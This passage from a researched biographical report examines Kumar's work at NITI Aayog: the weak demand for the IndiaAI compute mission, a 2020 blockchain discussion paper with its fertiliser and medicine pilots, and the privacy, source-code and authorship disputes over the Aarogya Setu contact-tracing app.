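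Demand now seems to be the bigger problem. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and that suppliers would be able to sell computing time abroad. By August the mission had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 38,000 GPUs could supply that in about ten days, although the total may leave out the companies building large Indian models. Spending has also been slow. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reported that the government cut its estimate of the mission's 2025–26 spending from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore.

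Sahdev argues that the mission spends too much on computing, which gets cheaper every year without public help, and too little on data in India's languages. This is a fair objection to the present programme, but it applies less to the 2020 paper, because NITI Aayog wrote that paper when Indian researchers had very few suitable machines. Its 2018 strategy had also treated poor data as a separate barrier.

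### When to use a blockchain

Roy also named Kumar first among the four writers of NITI Aayog's *Blockchain*, a draft discussion paper from January 2020. The others were Mahindru, Punit Shukla and Aalekh Sharan. Each organisation on a blockchain holds its own copy of the ledger. Nobody can add an entry unless the others agree, and old entries are very hard to change because later ones depend on them.

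The paper is fairly sceptical about blockchain. It describes "massive hype" around the technology and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that about nine in ten blockchain projects in supply chains would suffer from "fatigue" by 2023 because they lacked strong uses. It advises officials to ask first whether they have a real problem and a business reason to solve it. If they do, they should then work through nine further points, which NITI Aayog adapted from a World Economic Forum test.

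Its main example is a pilot with Gujarat Narmada Valley Fertilisers & Chemicals (GNFC), a large manufacturer. Farmers in India buy fertiliser below cost, and the government pays the manufacturer the difference as a subsidy after the sale. To claim the subsidy, GNFC had to collect shop invoices each week, have an auditor authorise them and send them to the Department of Fertilisers. It claimed transport costs separately each month. The subsidy took three to four months to arrive, and GNFC had to finance its business in the meantime. NITI Aayog worked with the consultancy PwC and the chipmaker Intel to see whether a blockchain could speed up the payments.

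| Test | The fertiliser pilot |
|---|---|
| Is there a need for fewer intermediaries? | Yes: claims involved several record systems, as well as accountants, warehouses and retailers |
| Are several parties involved? | Yes |
| Can a digital record represent the goods? | Yes: delivery notes and invoices stand for the fertiliser |
| Can there be a permanent record that everyone trusts? | Yes: warehouses confirm shipments and a certifying agency authorises them |
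| Do several parties need to update it? | Yes: the manufacturer, warehouses, retailers, accountants and the department |
| Is the number of transactions manageable? | Yes, despite a fair amount of sales data |
| Can it hold transactions only? | Yes: it records movements and claims but not, for example, chemical composition |
| Can it work without trusted third parties? | Partly: software can check quantity, but an agency must still check quality |
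| Does someone need control over how it works? | No answer for the pilot; if so, a private blockchain with approved members is better |

The test helps rule out unsuitable uses, such as tracking wheat, which is hard to follow on a blockchain because it becomes flour and then bread. It is less useful for showing that a blockchain is better than an ordinary database, which many organisations can also update. A blockchain is most useful when those organisations do not trust any one member of the group to run the database. In this case, the Department of Fertilisers paid the subsidy and already ran a central system that received shop invoices in real time, so improving that system might have been enough. The paper acknowledges that other databases can solve some of these problems more cheaply, but it does not compare the pilot with such a database.

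NITI Aayog also revised the test using what it learned from its projects, so the pilot's good score is not independent evidence that the test works.

The paper reports that GNFC received confirmation of deliveries within minutes and that certifying the quantity took almost no time instead of a few weeks. Digital records replaced paper ones, and staff could complete forms with a few clicks instead of a few hundred keystrokes. Any shared digital system could have produced much of this improvement. The paper does not report how long the subsidy took to arrive afterwards, although the pilot's purpose was to shorten that wait.

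TERI lists the fertiliser and medicine pilots among Kumar's "key initiatives". He was probably responsible for them at NITI Aayog, while its partners supplied the technology.

### Medicines, land records and certificates

The medicine pilot addressed counterfeit drugs. A government survey had found that about 3% of drugs in India were substandard or counterfeit, and NITI Aayog's interviews suggested that most fakes entered the supply chain after medicines left the factory. The pilot put barcodes on packages and recorded each change of hands on a blockchain. Sensors tracked location and temperature, so a buyer could check where a medicine had come from and whether it had stayed cool enough.

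Indian law did not require the barcodes the system needed on medicines for the domestic market, so the companies had to stick them on by hand and scan packages at every stage. NITI Aayog concluded that it would have to convince the companies of the long-term savings. It listed better tracking as a benefit, but did not report how many packages the system tracked, what it cost or whether it caught any fakes. Because a barcode identifies only the package, the system could miss fake pills in a genuine box.

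NITI Aayog built a prototype for land records in Chandigarh, where officials had already given every plot an identification number and mapped its owners. Most of India has no such records, and a blockchain would make a disputed or false entry harder to correct. Another obstacle was that the law required people to register a sale in person. The fourth project, SuperCert, let employers check educational certificates. NITI Aayog developed it with the company Bitgram and the Indian School of Business, where Kumar had studied, and expected to try it on one of the school's courses within weeks.

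The paper's main practical lesson is that a blockchain can protect a record from tampering but cannot make it accurate ("garbage in, garbage out"). NITI Aayog planned to expand some of the pilots but did not specify which. It left its policy recommendations for a second part, due within weeks, that would cover a national blockchain platform, a digital coin tied to the rupee, and whether India needed a cryptocurrency market. According to TERI's biography of Kumar, he was developing a national action plan for blockchain, which may well have been this second part.

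### The cancer image bank

Both of Kumar's government-era biographies also list an Imaging BioBank for Cancer. TERI describes it as a database of scans and tissue images from India, with expert labels and patients' clinical details. Researchers would use it to build tools that predict how a cancer will develop, especially cancers common in India. Neither biography gives the number of images collected, the hospitals that took part or whether the database ever opened to researchers, so they show that Kumar worked on the project but not that he completed it.

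## The Aarogya Setu contact-tracing app and Kumar's defence of it

Aarogya Setu ("bridge to health"), which Kumar publicly defended, was an app meant to trace the people an infected user had met. People could spread the virus before they had symptoms and could rarely name every stranger they had stood near, but a phone could keep a list of those encounters. The dispute was over how much else the phone recorded and who could see the data.

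### How the app worked

Users registered with a phone number and gave their name, age, sex, profession and the countries they had visited in the previous 30 days. According to Cuttack District Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions on Aarogya Setu App* (2023), these details went straight to a government server, along with the user's location at the time. The server then issued a digital ID, which the app used in place of the person's name.

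From then on, the app kept two records on the phone, a list of encounters and a log of the phone's GPS position every 15 minutes. When two phones with the app came within Bluetooth range, they exchanged IDs and noted the time and place. According to *Aarogya Setu App*, an article in *Informatics*, the magazine of the government's IT agency, the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the phones also recorded the distance between them and the length of the meeting.

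Both records stayed on the phone unless the user tested positive or their answers to a health questionnaire suggested infection. But Sawant (2020) reported for Firstpost that the app sent the user's location to the server every time they filled in the questionnaire.

Suppose a shop assistant tests positive. The Indian Council of Medical Research, which keeps the database of cases, notifies the authorities, and her phone's two records go to the server. The server finds the IDs of everyone she met in the previous 14 days and estimates each person's risk from how often and how closely they met. A customer who spent half an hour at her counter might see a high-risk warning and advice to isolate, while one who passed at a distance might be told only to watch for symptoms. Officials can match the IDs to names and phone numbers and use her location log to decide where to disinfect or where to test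 more people. The server keeps her data until 60 days after she is declared cured.

None of this helps a customer who does not have the app. In late April 2020, a little over 6% of Indians used it, according to Srivastava's *How India is using its contact tracing app Aarogya Setu to prevent*. If those users had been spread evenly across the country, both people would have had the app in about 0.4% of encounters. The share was probably higher in cities, where smartphones are more common.

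By about the end of June, the app had identified 1.23 million Bluetooth contacts. MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, reported in a statement reprinted by SCC Online (2020) that almost 25% of the contacts advised to get tested were positive, compared with 7–8% of everyone tested. This suggests that the app directed tests to people who were more likely to be infected. However, its advice also took symptoms into account, and ordinary contact tracing might have found many of the same cases.

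### From launch to deletion

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 or 17 March 2020 | Work begins, according to Kumar |
| 2 April | The government launches the app |
| 15 April | NITI Aayog announces 50 million downloads in 13 days |
| 1 May | The government makes the app mandatory for employees |
| 11 May | MeitY issues a protocol on the use of the app's data |
| 17 May | The app becomes voluntary again |
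| 26 May | NITI Aayog opens the source code of the Android version |
| August | The iPhone code follows |
| By 24 November | The government has released the server code |
| 1 April 2021 | Date the government gives for deleting the contact-tracing data |

Aarogya Setu's downloads are poor evidence that people trusted the app. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the nation to install it on 14 April, the telecoms department sent daily text messages promoting it, and food delivery companies required their couriers to use it before the government's own order. NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, pointed out that Facebook had taken 19 months to reach 50 million users (Udayavani's *Aarogya Setu becomes world fastest app to reach 50 mn download* (2020)), but Facebook had no such government campaign behind it.

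The order of 1 May applied to public and private employees and made the heads of organisations responsible for full coverage. The government withdrew it after what MediaNama called "immense pressure from civil society and the public".

### Kumar's claims and what happened later

Kumar answered the app's critics in an April interview with the technology news site Gadgets 360. The site asked two people to respond to his answers: Sidharth Deb of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group in Delhi, and Prasanth Sugathan of SFLC.in, a legal organisation that campaigns for software freedom.

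Kumar said the app needed GPS to find new hotspots and to see which direction the infection was moving. "We don't use location on an individual basis," he said, adding that location data reached the server only if a user was infected or at high risk. Sugathan replied that the data remained linked to a phone number and so to a person. Deb worried that even combined data could expose particular communities to discrimination.

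Sugathan was right. The official answers published by the Cuttack District Administration say that the government might map the places an infected person had visited over 14 days, using their personal information where necessary. They also show that the server collected every user's location at registration. Kumar's description fits the hotspot maps but not the tracing of individual patients.

The app's use of GPS was also unusual. LSE (2020) cites an international index in which only three other countries, Bahrain, Norway and Qatar, collected both Bluetooth and location data. India could not use the contact-tracing system built by Google and Apple because that system prohibited location tracking.

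Kumar described a "kill switch" that would delete data from the phone after 30 days and from the server after 45, or after 60 for people at risk. Sugathan doubted that it applied to the server, and Deb thought the terms gave the government grounds to keep some data. The published rules did cover the server, but the 60 days started only when a patient was declared cured. Deb was right, because the rules also let the government keep registration details for as long as the account existed, or longer if another law required it. Kumar had left out this important exception.

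The government says it has deleted the contact-tracing data. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told parliament this in *Aarogya Setu Data Accessibility and Sharing Protocol* (2022), and the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare gave the date as 1 April 2021 in *Protocol for Aarogya Setu Data* (2024). Neither answer mentions an outside check. The health ministry said only health officials had seen the data, while MeitY also listed the disaster-management authorities. A lawyer from the Internet Freedom Foundation told ThePrint (2023) that there were still gaps in the timeline.

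Critics also wanted users to be able to delete their own data. Kumar said the government had no such plans at that point. A later update let users delete their accounts.

Kumar was more defensive about the source code, which outside experts wanted to inspect for security flaws and hidden data collection. He told Gadgets 360 that the government intended to publish it but the team was busy adding features. He said India should not be compared with Singapore, which had opened its app's code, because Singapore had only about five million people. A country's size has little to do with how hard it is to publish code. Sugathan said updating a public copy took a minute. Deb accepted that the government might not be able to publish the code immediately but wanted a timetable.

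In The Quint's *‘Committed to Making Aarogya Setu Open Source Soon’*, Kumar went further, calling publishing the app's code "not a possibility but a commitment" that would be met once the app was stable. He said experts, including IIT Madras professor V. Kamakoti, had already tested the code, but The Quint noted that nobody had published the results. According to IISc's *Aarogya Setu*, Kamakoti was also on the team that built the app, so his review was not independent.

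NITI Aayog kept the promise to release the app's code for Android, which 98% of users were on, less than eight weeks after launch. The server code, which would show how the government handled data after it left the phone, took about six months longer. In the meantime, *Statement on Arogya Setu Source Code Release under Apache License*, from the free-software group FSCI, pointed out that nobody could confirm that the published code matched the app people downloaded. Kumar was right that the code would come out, but for most of 2020 critics could check only part of the system.

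Kumar said that private individuals had volunteered to work with government bodies to build the app, while NIC alone controlled the data. Deb replied that such a partnership needed a law to hold it accountable, and that NIC's systems might be linked to other government databases. Sugathan added that the app relied on servers run by Amazon and Google.

Deb's prediction about databases came true. IFF obtained the minutes of the government group that oversaw the app, and Garg and Jain summarise them in *Internal govt documents provide insight into the creation and expansion of Aarogya*. The group decided to send the Bluetooth contacts of confirmed patients to a national COVID-19 portal, where district and state officers could see them and arrange tests. It also arranged for the app and Ayushman Bharat, a government health programme, to share data. Officials could hardly contact anyone without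 this kind of sharing, but the phrase "controlled by NIC" was misleading about how widely the data was shared.

The government never passed a law for the app. A senior official told Rediff (2020) that a law was unnecessary and that the priority was the epidemic. MeitY's protocol, issued in May 2020, almost six weeks after launch, limited data sharing and retention, but it was an executive order. India still did not have the general data protection law recommended in the 2018 strategy, which Kumar had helped write.

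Kumar confirmed plans to add AI, remote health care and versions for simpler phones. Deb objected that this expansion broke the principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation uses data only for the purpose for which it collected them. The objection is weak for the simpler phones, since a telephone line and a version for Jio handsets extended the same service to poorer people. It is much stronger for the app's later additions, which included travel passes and a QR code that offices and shopping centres could scan to check a visitor's health status.

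Kumar called the app "a temporary solution to a temporary problem", but The Caravan's *From Aadhaar to Aarogya Setu, Vidhi's questionable role in technology-related policy making* (2020) also quotes him describing it as an "initial building block for India Health Stack", a planned national system of health records. The second description proved more accurate. The contact tracing ended, but the government turned Aarogya Setu into a general health app for booking doctors and receiving test results. The Digital India website still listed it in March 2026.

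### The dispute over who built it

On 1 August 2020, the activist Saurav Das used India's right-to-information law to ask for the files on the app's creation, including the original proposal, approvals, minutes and correspondence with private contributors. NIC replied that it "does not hold the information", although the app's website listed NIC as the app's designer and developer. MeitY passed the request to its National e-Governance Division, which replied about two months later that the matter did not concern it.

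The Central Information Commission, which hears complaints under the law, questioned the officials on 22 October. A MeitY official could say only that NITI Aayog had provided inputs. Four days later, in an interim order, *Saurav Das vs Central Public Information Officer* (2020), the commissioner called the officials' failure to explain who had created the app "extremely preposterous" and asked four of them why she should not penalise them. According to The Caravan, NITI Aayog had also said that it did not have the information when IFF asked it that spring about the app's legal basis and data rules, and had referred the request to NIC.

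MeitY responded on 28 October that NIC had developed the app in about 21 days with volunteers from industry and academia, and that the contributors' names had been public since May. This addressed the headlines more fully than Das's request, which had sought documents as well as names. Some of those documents existed, since MeitY gave IFF the oversight group's minutes on 10 November.

At a second hearing, the officials apologised and explained that the information had been scattered across departments. The commissioner accepted this, found no intention to conceal anything and imposed no penalty (Sarna, 2020, in *Saurav Das vs Deptt Of Information Technology*). Das challenged the decision, and in January 2021 the Delhi High Court held that the issues "deserve examination" and ordered both sides to list what the government had and had not provided (*Saurav Das vs Central Public Information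 Officer*, 2021). Poor coordination plausibly explains what happened at the October hearing, but it also supports Deb's warning about accountability.

Accounts of Kumar's role vary. MediaNama wrote that he had "spearheaded the Aarogya Setu project at NITI Aayog". The Org goes further, saying he "conceptualized and led the development" of the app, while Uber credits him only with contributing to it. MediaNama also interviewed Kumar in April alongside Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who drafted the app's privacy policy, but the interview is behind a paywall and there appears to be no free transcript or recording.

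Some reporting supports the idea that Kumar was involved from the start. Gadgets 360 reported that NITI Aayog was already developing a tracking app called CoWin-20 in March, and The Quint relayed a report that Aarogya Setu was the final version of that app. However, neither article names Kumar, and the basic concept was not new, since in February China had introduced an app to warn people of close contacts.

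The claim that Kumar led the app's development is harder to accept. MeitY's top official, Ajay Sawhney, recruited Lalitesh Katragadda, a former head of Google India's engineering centre, because he wanted someone senior "at the helm of managing the product" (Mishra, in *Meet architects of Aarogya Setu, the app meant to stem Covid-19 spread*). Sawhney said the team had about 80 people and that government agencies and the private sector contributed almost equally. The government's list of contributors initially had 71 names.

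MediaNama's wording fits this evidence best. Kumar led NITI Aayog's work on the app and defended it in public, Katragadda managed the product, and NIC ran the system with help from volunteers.
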